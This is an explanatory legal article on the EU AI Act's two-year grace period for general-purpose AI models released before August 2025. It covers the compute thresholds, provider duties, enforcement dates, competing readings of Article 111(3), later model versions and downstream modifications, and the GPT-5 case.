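# The EU AI Act's grace period for general-purpose AI models released before August 2025

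## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and when they began

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect in stages until August 2028. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Since 2 August 2025, the companies that supply these models have had to document them, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, for the most powerful models, manage the risks. Under Article 111(3), a company whose model was already on the EU market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those two years are the grace period, and the models that benefit from it are called legacy models.

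Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use, and regulates them according to the risk of each use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk in its overview page, *AI Act*. They range from banned practices, such as social scoring, through high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, to uses with little or no risk. A general-purpose model fits badly into that scheme because the same model can be used in both a recruitment tool and a recipe finder. The Commission proposed the law in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable, the Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) added the chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter grades models by their capabilities, regardless of how they are later used.

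### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into many products. This definition has no numerical threshold, which leaves room for dispute over borderline models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025; "the Guidelines") provides a numerical test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation such as a multiplication, so the figure measures the total arithmetic used in training.

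The Commission uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, as a proxy for generality, though it acknowledges that the proxy is imperfect. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples. About 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of data, and the Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality.

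*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission raised the threshold tenfold from the draft's 10^22. The Commission did so because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not regard as typical of what the Act should cover. When the Guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the final threshold and another 126 that were possibly above it.

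The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech or only writes songs falls outside Chapter V even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its range of tasks is narrow. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold still counts as a general-purpose model because it is good at a wide range of things.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A provider can do this by offering access through an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), uploading the model for download, or putting it inside a chatbot or phone app. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as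 those based inside it, and normally must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The Act sets heavier duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The concern is that the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, and that this harm could spread through the products that depend on them. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for being a general-purpose model. The total is counted broadly. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, provided that the data is not publicly accessible.

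A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the matter. The argument has to be about the model itself, for example that its benchmark results fall well short of those of the leading models. The Commission does not accept the argument that good safeguards around a model make it harmless. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities.

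### What providers owe, and to whom

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under Article 53, unless an exemption applies. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording now in force. The duties are easiest to tell apart by who receives the result.

- Authorities can ask for the technical documentation, a file on how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider has to keep the file up to date and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority requests it.
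- Businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems receive a separate set of information. It has to be good enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.
- Copyright holders benefit from a policy that the provider must put in place to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider has to detect and respect the notices with which rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining.
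- The public receives the training-content summary, a description of the content used to train the model, which the provider publishes in a template from the AI Office.

The training-content summary is the only one of the four that Article 53 requires providers to publish. A provider could keep complete technical documentation for years without journalists, researchers or ordinary users seeing it. The effects of the grace period therefore depend on which document is delayed, because delaying a confidential file affects different people, in different ways, than delaying a public one.

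Providers of systemic-risk models have considerably more duties, owed mainly to the AI Office. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. They may have to do this before training ends, because developers allocate computing power in advance and can calculate the total. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Risk assessment and mitigation must continue throughout the model's lifecycle, not just before release.

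Providers do not have to prepare technical documentation, provide information for businesses or appoint an EU representative if they release a model free of charge under a genuine open-source licence and publish its weights (the learned parameters), its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

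### The AI Office, the Code of Practice and the Guidelines

National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce Chapter V against providers of general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office, which supervises them. The office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported days before the office's powers began that its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

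Article 53 is short, and the Act does not explain how detailed a provider's documentation should be or what a sound risk assessment looks like. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives that guidance. It covers transparency and copyright for all providers, and safety and security for those with systemic-risk models. The law firm Arendt reports that by 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

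Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a provider complies. The Code therefore gives its signatories less protection than harmonised standards would. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Until they exist, the Code is the nearest substitute.

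The Code covers how to comply, while the Guidelines, which the Commission issued on 18 July 2025, cover who has to comply, with which models and from when. The Guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. They are still the best available prediction of what a provider will face, because the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, but the 10^23 threshold appears only in the Guidelines, so a court could reject it.

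In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In Chapter V, it changed only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The passage in the Guidelines that describes this power is therefore out of date. The Omnibus did not change Article 111(3).

### Three dates, and why people confuse two of them

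| Date | What changes for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to models that providers place on the EU market from this day on |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of legacy models must comply |

Under Article 113, the Act as a whole applies from the middle date, 2 August 2026, with exceptions that start certain chapters earlier or later. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text. Chapter V is one of the exceptions and applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order changes are in Chapter IX, where only an article on confidentiality is excepted, so those powers began on the general date. The article on fines for model providers is in a chapter that started early, but the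 legislators excluded that article from the early start.

For a year, new models were therefore subject to duties that nobody could yet enforce. In its answer to a question about the change, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says that providers of the most advanced models already had to comply during that year.

The grace period under Article 111(3) runs until August 2027, but many people understandably also use the term for the year without enforcement, which ended in August 2026 when the Commission gained its powers. On 3 August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported the new powers under a headline that ended with "The grace period is over." Four months later, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* discussed the same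 date under the heading "The end of the grace period". Both are right about the Commission's powers, but a reader who knows of only one grace period could wrongly conclude that the documents for a model from 2024 were due in August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) uses a more exact word, "enforceable", in its headline.

The official timelines may add to the confusion about the deadline for legacy models. In the current version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the entry for 2 August 2027 mentions only regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that member states have to set up. The Parliament's timeline also omits legacy models. In an older version of its timeline, from before the Omnibus, the Commission gave 2 August 2027 as the date of the Act's "full roll-out". That made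 it look like the final deadline for everything and obscured the separate deadline that providers of legacy models had that day.

The Omnibus then added another transition period with confusingly similar dates. Under the new Article 111(4), providers of AI systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video, and that were on the market before 2 August 2026, have until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's rule on marking such content. The marking rule applies to systems and does not affect the Chapter V duties for models. A company with a chatbot from early 2025 may well have to meet both this deadline and the one for models.

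The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page is a safer reference because it lists all three Chapter V dates together. For example, a company might have released one model in June 2025 and a separately trained one in October 2025. The duties have applied to the October model since its release, and the Commission has been able to fine the company for failing to meet them since 2 August 2026. The company has until 2 August 2027 to bring the June model into compliance, just under eight months from early December 2026.

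## What the transition rule postpones

Article 111(3) covers every provider that first supplied a general-purpose model in the EU before 2 August 2025. Such a provider "shall take the necessary steps" to comply with the Act's obligations by 2 August 2027. It has to work out what several parts of this wording mean before it knows what it must do today.

The duties fall on the company, but the cut-off date applies to each model separately, based on the day the company first supplied it in the EU. The European Commission's Guidelines treat a model that a company had trained by 2 August 2025 but planned to release later as a new model, with duties from the start.

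Article 111(3) most likely postpones only a company's duties as the provider of the legacy model. It refers to obligations "laid down in this Regulation", a phrase that is wider than the legislators can sensibly have meant. Many model providers also supply chatbots and other AI systems, for which the Act has separate rules. If the phrase covered all of a company's duties under the Act, one old model would let it put off its duties for all its chatbots. The rest of the Act also supports the narrower reading. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the bans on certain AI practices apply to every AI system, whatever its age. The legislators also gave older content generators their own, much shorter transition period in 2026, which would make little sense for companies that already had until 2027.

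The "necessary steps" depend on the duty, but most consist of writing documents and setting up procedures. The Commission does not insist that providers retrain old models. Article 111(3) does not list the steps, set milestones or require progress reports.

The date is slightly ambiguous too, because "by 2 August 2027" can apply to taking the steps or to complying. A provider would have a weak argument that it only had to try by then, since a provider that falls short of compliance has hardly taken all the necessary steps. The Commission also treats the date as a deadline for compliance. The day before the rules began to apply, it announced that legacy models "must ensure compliance" by August 2027 (the announcement appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

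### Does a provider owe anything before August 2027?

The transition rule has two possible readings. On the postponement reading, the provider of a legacy model has no duties under Chapter V for that model until August 2027. On the preparation reading, the provider must already be working towards compliance but does not have to achieve it until then.

The literal wording of Article 111(3) supports the preparation reading. "Shall take the necessary steps" is an instruction to act, and nothing in the provision exempts legacy models from the Act. The legislators did write an exemption in Article 111(2), under which the Act "shall apply" to older high-risk systems "only if" their design changes significantly. A lawyer who assumes that legislators choose their words deliberately could conclude that the Act already covers legacy models and merely gives them a later deadline.

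Published explanations mostly favour the postponement reading. The European Commission wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to legacy models. The law firm Simmons & Simmons likewise took the view in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that these models would not be subject to the requirements until then, calling the clause "grandfathering", the usual term for exempting things that existed before a rule.

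The Commission's answer is not careful enough to settle the matter. It gives 31 December 2030 as the date for older high-risk systems used by public authorities, when Article 111(2) sets 2 August 2030. But the Commission does seem to read the phrase "take the necessary steps to comply" consistently. The Act also requires this of providers of those high-risk systems, and the Commission again paraphrased it as a date from which the Act applies.

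The Guidelines are less direct. In paragraph 109, the European Commission states that the Chapter V duties apply from 2 August 2025, then introduces Article 111(3) with "However", which suggests an exception. In paragraph 110, it acknowledges that providers of legacy models may face difficulties in the months after August 2025 and promises them the AI Office's support. This suggests that the Commission expects them to be working on compliance during those months, though not necessarily that it requires this. Two paragraphs later, the Commission also uses the phrase "the necessary steps" for new models, whose duties had already begun. There the phrase simply describes how a company becomes compliant, so it is less likely to name a separate duty for legacy models. The Commission also asks providers who expect trouble with new models to explain how and when they will comply, but it does not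 ask providers of legacy models for such a plan.

In paragraph 115, the Commission writes that from 2 August 2026 it will enforce all obligations with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". Taken alone, this sentence would include legacy models. But that reading would contradict both paragraph 109 and the Act, and the surrounding text is about models released after August 2025, so a provider can reasonably read the sentence as limited to those.

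On balance, the transition rule seems to postpone the individual duties. A provider that has no technical documentation for a legacy model in December 2026 is probably not in breach of Article 53. The provider may still owe some effort to prepare in the meantime, but that effort is very hard to measure or enforce because the rule sets no milestones.

The choice of reading makes little difference to a provider that means to comply. If the documents will take six months, it has to start by the beginning of February 2027 on either reading. The choice matters more when a provider does nothing or makes its own task harder. Suppose a company deletes its records of an old model's training data in early 2027 to save on storage. On the preparation reading, the deletion looks like an immediate breach, because it is the opposite of a necessary step. On the postponement reading, the company has not yet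 broken any duty under Chapter V, although it may be unable to write a proper training-content summary by the deadline.

The choice of reading also affects businesses that build on a model, which can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) that the model's provider has infringed the Act. On the postponement reading, a business that receives no information about a legacy model has no infringement to complain of before August 2027. The choice affects lawsuits too. Simmons & Simmons warned that private parties could sue over non-compliant new models from 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. It assumed that Article 111(3) protected older models, which is true only if the postponement reading is correct.

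### Which duties wait

Article 111(3) postpones all four basic duties under Article 53 for a legacy model, as well as the additional duties for systemic-risk models, because it does not distinguish between duties. How much a company gains from the delay varies, because it owes some duties separately for each model and can meet others once for all its models.

The technical documentation, the information for businesses and the training-content summary are specific to each model, so the grace period postpones all three in full for an older model, even if the company has already documented a newer one. The European Commission accepts a single copyright policy for all of a provider's models, however, so a company that has released a new model since August 2025 should already have one. For that company, the grace period only postpones applying the policy to the older model.

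Before the AI Act, the EU's 2019 copyright directive already required developers to get permission to mine works that rights holders had reserved, except for scientific research. Negotiators noted this in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The grace period in Article 111(3) postpones the AI Act's duty to have a policy for respecting those reservations, but it is not a defense for a developer that ignored them in 2024.

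For systemic-risk models, the rule postpones not only documentation but also risk management and the reporting of serious incidents, which according to the Guidelines include serious cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters. If someone stole the parameters of a legacy systemic-risk model in December 2026, the provider would probably have no duty under Article 55 to report it, though other laws or its own commitments might require a report. Some safeguards will cover old models anyway. A company that secures its data centres for a new model presumably also protects anything else stored there, and the Commission accepts that providers can develop some measures once and use them for several models.

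The wording of Article 111(3) also covers notification, because notification is an obligation under the Act. This is less obvious because many legacy models met the 10^25 threshold long before the two-week limit for reporting it applied. The Guidelines support this reading, since the Commission expected notifications within two weeks of 2 August 2025 only for models that providers meant to release after that date, whether already trained, in training or planned. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* also mentions notification only under newly released models in its summary of the timetable.

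The Guidelines do not explain how the two-week limit works for a legacy model. The safest assumption is that the notification must arrive by 2 August 2027, without a further two weeks, because the provider must comply with everything by that date. Providers have little reason to wait until then, because a notification mainly has to contain an estimate of the training compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how they calculated it.

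Since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to designate a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative, and nothing in Article 111(3) prevents it from designating a legacy model. The consequences for the provider are less clear. The Guidelines require a provider to comply with the additional duties from the moment it learns of the designation, with no exception for legacy models. But those duties are also obligations under the Act, and the Guidelines cannot override Article 111(3). The provider of a designated legacy model would therefore have a good argument that it still has until August 2027 to comply.

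The duty to appoint an EU representative is the hardest to apply to legacy models. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint one *before* it places a model on the EU market, but legacy models were already on the market when the duty began. Article 54 is more naturally read together with Article 111(3), so that the provider must appoint a representative by August 2027, though one could argue that the duty never applies to such a model. The question matters only for non-EU providers that have released no new models in the EU since August 2025, because the others should already have a representative.

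### How the clause came about

The clause seems to have been added late in the negotiations. The European Parliament's June 2023 position on the Act included requirements for what it called foundation models, but its transition article dealt only with AI systems. That article already contained the phrase about "necessary steps", in a provision that would have given providers and users of high-risk systems for public authorities two years from the Act's entry into force to comply. The negotiators appear to have reused the phrase for models, which is another reason not to rely heavily on its wording.

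By early October 2023, according to the Council of the European Union, negotiators had prepared joint wording for Articles 70 to 85, including the transition article. The rules for models were much less advanced. *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023) explains that the Council had wanted to regulate general-purpose *systems*, while the Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models before anyone built them into a system. Before the last trilogue (a negotiation between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission), the Council of the European Union (2023) still listed foundation models, fines and entry into force among the points to settle. The compromise proposal of 6 December 2023 has articles on classifying models, on their providers' duties and on codes of practice, but none of these deals with models already on the market.

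The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December, and the resulting text contains the clause as Article 83(3). The Council's Presidency, the member state then chairing its meetings, explained the clause to the other governments in *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (Council of the European Union, 2024). Every model released before the model rules began to apply would have two years from the date they began to apply, that is, three years from the Act's entry into force, "to be brought in compliance". This would hold "irrespective of whether there is a substantial modification or not".

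The Presidency gave no reason for choosing two years, although it explained some related decisions. It argued that the four-year compromise for older high-risk systems in public authorities was close to the Council's original position, because such systems would almost certainly undergo a substantial modification within that time anyway. The stated reason for the one-year delay in the draft article on fines for model providers was to give them "sufficient time to adapt". The law firm Simmons & Simmons later defended the two years for legacy models as reflecting the time and effort that compliance takes, which is plausible but is the firm's explanation, not the negotiators'.

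In its note, the Presidency also called the year without fines "an additional grace period" for model providers, which helps explain the confusion over the term. The negotiators therefore knew that there were two periods, but they used "grace period" for the year without fines.

### What changed in 2026, and how the other transition clauses compare

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed other parts of Article 111 but left paragraph 3 alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together, with changes to paragraph 2 and a new paragraph 4, but marks no change to paragraph 3. Holistic AI's *Article 111*, whose publisher checked it against the EU's consolidated text, also keeps the deadline of 2 August 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* concludes more broadly that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose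 models.

The closest thing to an attempt to move the date came a year earlier. On 1 July 2025, before the Code of Practice and the Guidelines were published, Simmons & Simmons reported that member states and EU institutions were discussing whether to postpone all the rules for general-purpose models. A postponement would have changed when the duties began, and presumably also the cut-off for legacy models. The duties began on schedule a month later.

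The Omnibus postponed the high-risk deadlines but left the deadline for legacy models unchanged, which closed a gap between the two. Under the original timetable, a company with a new high-risk system, such as software that sorts CVs, had to comply from 2 August 2026. If it had built the system on a legacy model, it might have needed information that the model's provider did not have to supply for another year. The high-risk rules for such uses now apply from 2 December 2027, four months after the provider must supply that information.

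| Clause | What it covers | Cut-off for being on the market | When older products must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111(1) | AI components of certain large EU-wide IT systems | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| 111(2) | High-risk AI systems | Start of the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Only after a significant change in design |
| 111(2) | High-risk AI systems intended for public authorities | The same | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
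| 111(3) | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| 111(4) | AI systems that generate synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for the marking rule only |

Paragraph 4 is the provision most similar to the clause on models, since both require "necessary steps" by a fixed date. It gives providers much less time, four months, and covers only one duty. The preamble to the Omnibus describes those months as a "transitional period" in which providers could adapt their practices without disrupting the market. This slightly strengthens the postponement reading, because it shows the legislators using the same formula to give companies time.

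Under paragraph 2, by contrast, an older high-risk system stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If it never changes, it may stay outside them for good, unless it is intended for public authorities. According to the Omnibus preamble, a company that lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The company therefore has a reason to leave an old product unchanged, even where an update would improve it.

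Article 111(3) gives providers no incentive to leave a legacy model unchanged. They must comply with the full set of duties by 2 August 2027, whether they have kept improving the model or have not touched it since 2024.

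## Which models and later versions get the extra time

Most providers keep training their models and release new versions during the two-year grace period. For each version, they need to know whether it still counts as the legacy model or is a new model with duties from its first day on the market. The Act does not address this directly, but a provider can work it out in three steps from the Act's definition of "placing on the market" and two paragraphs of the Guidelines.

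1. Find out when someone first supplied the original model in the EU. If that was on or after 2 August 2025, the model is not a legacy model in its own right.
2. For each later release, find out whether it comes from the same large pre-training run as a legacy model. If it does, it shares that model's extra time.
3. Check who made the later release. Step 2 helps only the original provider and those working on its behalf. Anyone else has to compare the size of the change with the size of the original model.

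### The date of first supply in the EU

Only the first supply in the EU counts as placing a model on the market. Besides APIs, downloads, chatbots and phone apps, the European Commission lists software libraries, cloud services, physical copies and installation on a customer's own machines as ways to supply one. A model supplied through any of these before 2 August 2025 gets the extra time, even if the provider adds other channels later. For example, a model offered to European customers through an API in June 2025 and added to a cloud service in October is still a legacy model.

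Internal use can also count as placing a model on the EU market, if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. Suppose a bank trained its own general-purpose model, used it from March 2025 to decide on loan applications in Spain, and first sold access to it in November. Under the Commission's example, the model has been on the EU market since March. The Commission presumably wanted to stop companies from escaping the rules by keeping a model in-house, but here the bank gets extra time to comply because the March date falls before August.

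Laboratory work does not count, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Limited previews are harder to classify, and the Guidelines have no example of one. Whether a preview was free makes no difference. A preview looks like supply if European companies used the model in their ordinary business, and more like development if a few outside testers had access to find faults. The Commission wants to assess each case on its facts, so a provider that relies on a preview would do well to keep the contracts and access logs.

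The extra time depends on where a model was released as well as when. If a developer launched a model in the United States in May 2025 but didn't offer it in Europe until September, it counts as new under the Act.

Sometimes another company brings the model into the EU. Suppose a Canadian developer licensed a model to a Korean app maker in February 2025. According to the European Commission, the model enters the EU market when the app does. If the app reached European users in June 2025, the Canadian company has a legacy model, possibly without having planned to supply Europe. If the app arrived in October, the provider's duties for the model applied from then. The Canadian company is the provider in both cases, unless it had clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU, which would make the app maker the provider. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*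 advises companies to address this explicitly in their documents, even where a deal has no obvious link to the EU at first.

Several well-known models came out close to the cut-off:

| Model | Developer | Public launch | By launch date alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | Legacy |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Legacy |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | New |
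| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | New |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | New |

These are the companies' public launch dates, and a provider claiming the grace period would have to show that people in the EU had access in time. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin keep a list of training-content summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Its preliminary analysis lists Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss among the models that need a summary and do not seem to have one. Both were released three days after the cut-off. Whether their providers still get the two extra years depends on how the models were developed.

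### When a later version is the same model

Developers usually build a large model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. The developer then refines it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) so that it follows instructions or writes better code. One pre-training run can lead to many products, which the developer may release over several years under different names.

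The European Commission treats all of these as one model in paragraph 23 of the Guidelines. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes whatever the provider does with the model afterwards, before or after release. The Commission defines the lifecycle this broadly because the ways providers develop models can make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Providers may merge the parameters of several versions, store the parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation).

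The Commission applies this view to the transition rule in paragraph 109, where it quotes Article 111(3), adds that the rule covers legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and refers back to its section on lifecycles. Suppose a provider launched a model in the EU in April 2025, trained it further, and released the much better version in March 2026. The provider has until August 2027 to comply for the March version as well, even though it came out after the cut-off.

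A model built with a new large pre-training run does not get the extra time, because that run starts a new lifecycle. The Commission describes such a run as the "foundational" one, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning may follow. If the provider in the example had trained the March version from scratch, it would have had duties for that version from its release, even under the old name. Giving a further-trained version a new name does not make it a new model.

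Clifford Chance is more cautious, writing that the lifecycle passage would "lend weight to an argument" that modified versions keep the extra time. It considers the Guidelines incomplete on the point. The argument is stronger than that wording suggests, because the Commission connects the grace period to the lifecycle in paragraph 109. Still, a court could define a model more narrowly.

Earlier Commission working documents were stricter, according to Clifford Chance. They treated a model changed by its own provider as a distinct model if the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The final text applies the one-third test only to changes by other companies.

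The difference is large for a provider that trains heavily after pre-training. Suppose a provider trained a legacy model with 3.0×10^25 FLOP and adds 2.0×10^25 FLOP, two thirds of the original amount, in 2026. Under the working documents, the result would have been a new model with duties from its release, but under the final text it is still the same model and keeps the August 2027 deadline. The Guidelines set no upper limit, so the provider could in principle add more compute than it used for the original and still keep the extra time.

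Without a limit, whether a later version gets the extra time depends on what counts as a new large pre-training run, and the Commission's short definition leaves some cases open. For example, a provider might take the parameters of a 2024 model and train them on a huge new dataset. This is further development of an existing model, which suggests the same lifecycle. But if the new run produces most of the model's general capabilities, it also fits the description of a foundational run. The provider would be safer treating the result as a new model.

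Whether a distilled model counts as new is unclear for another reason. The Commission cites distillation as one reason it defined a model broadly, which suggests that a provider's small model can belong to the same lifecycle as the large one it learned from. But in the Guidelines, the Commission also tells providers that they need not count the large model's training compute towards the small model's total, which would be odd if the two were one model. A small model that had its own large pre-training run is probably new, even if it later learned from an older one.

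Further training can also move a legacy model into the stricter class. Suppose a model from early 2025 took 0.8×10^25 FLOP to train, and its provider adds 0.4×10^25 in 2026. The total passes 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. Providers have to track their compute for this reason. But the model is still a legacy model, and the grace period covers the additional duties too. On the Commission's reading, a company could therefore create a systemic-risk model in 2026 and have until August 2027 to carry out the required risk assessment.

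### When another company changes a legacy model

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, a company that independently changes someone else's model. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on the same additional data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed amount would have treated the two unequally.

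If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant legal or indicative threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The following table applies these rules to the legacy model of 3.0×10^25 FLOP. One third of that figure is 1.0×10^25.

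| Change after 2 August 2025 | Compute added (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further | 2.0×10^25 | Same model, extra time until August 2027 |
| The provider starts a new large pre-training run | Any amount | New model, duties from its release |
| Another company modifies the model | 1.2×10^25 | That company has duties at once for its change |
| Another company modifies the model and knows the original figure | 0.5×10^25 | Probably no duties as a model provider |
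| Another company modifies the model and cannot know or estimate the original figure | 0.5×10^25 | Probably duties at once for its change |

If two companies make the same change to a model, the one that doesn't know the original model's compute figure can thus be worse off. Asking the original provider for the figure could save a company a good deal of work, though a provider that has not yet documented its legacy model may be slow to answer.

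The company that added 1.2×10^25 FLOP has to document only what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need to cover only the data it added. But because the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the changed model is one too, so the company must also notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models. The original provider still has until August 2027 to comply.

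The Guidelines give no example of a modified legacy model, so this result is an inference. Clifford Chance draws the same inference, but says only that the rules "seem" to apply to such a modifier and expects difficulties in practice. The inference is reasonable because the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle covers work by or for the original provider and expressly treats other companies' changes separately. But if a modifier placed its changed version on the EU market before 2 August 2025, that version meets the date test on its own.

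Many businesses fine-tune a model through the provider's API and never hold its parameters, so it is not obvious who has modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and regards control over the parameters as an important factor. If the original provider keeps that control, the modification is arguably the provider's own and therefore part of the legacy model's lifecycle. Few businesses will need this argument, because ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach that limit.

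### GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The unsigned article *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026) says the news outlet Euractiv reported in August 2025 that the model appeared to lack the training-content summary and copyright policy the Act requires. The article concludes from the release date that GPT-5 had no transition period.

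Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future took the same view in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). They pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (its voluntary report on the model) describes the training data in a single sentence. That sentence mentions public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

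Under the Commission's reading, the deadline for GPT-5 depends on how it was trained, not just its release date. If OpenAI built GPT-5 from the same large pre-training run as a model it already supplied in the EU, GPT-5 is a later version of a legacy model and OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply. If GPT-5 had its own large pre-training run, the duties applied from 7 August 2025. Neither article deals with this possibility.

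The Commission seems to have recognized the difficulty. Before enforcement began in August 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models fell under the immediate obligations. The report does not name GPT-5, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission thought about that model.

OpenAI has since published summaries for several later models. On its help page *EU AI Act*, it says it does so in accordance with its obligations under Article 53(1)(d), but it does not discuss the grace period. The most informative summary is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated 30 July 2026, which gives 11 December 2025 as the date the model entered the EU market. Under "Model dependencies", OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model"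 and that the information on training data applies to all subsequent releases in the model's lifecycle.

OpenAI is therefore using the Commission's concept of a lifecycle, and it presents GPT-5.2 as the start of one. The summary covers GPT-5.2 and what came after it, but not GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. It mentions GPT-5 only as one of several models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-5.2. Evidently OpenAI does not think that training a new model on an older model's output makes the new model a modification of the old one.

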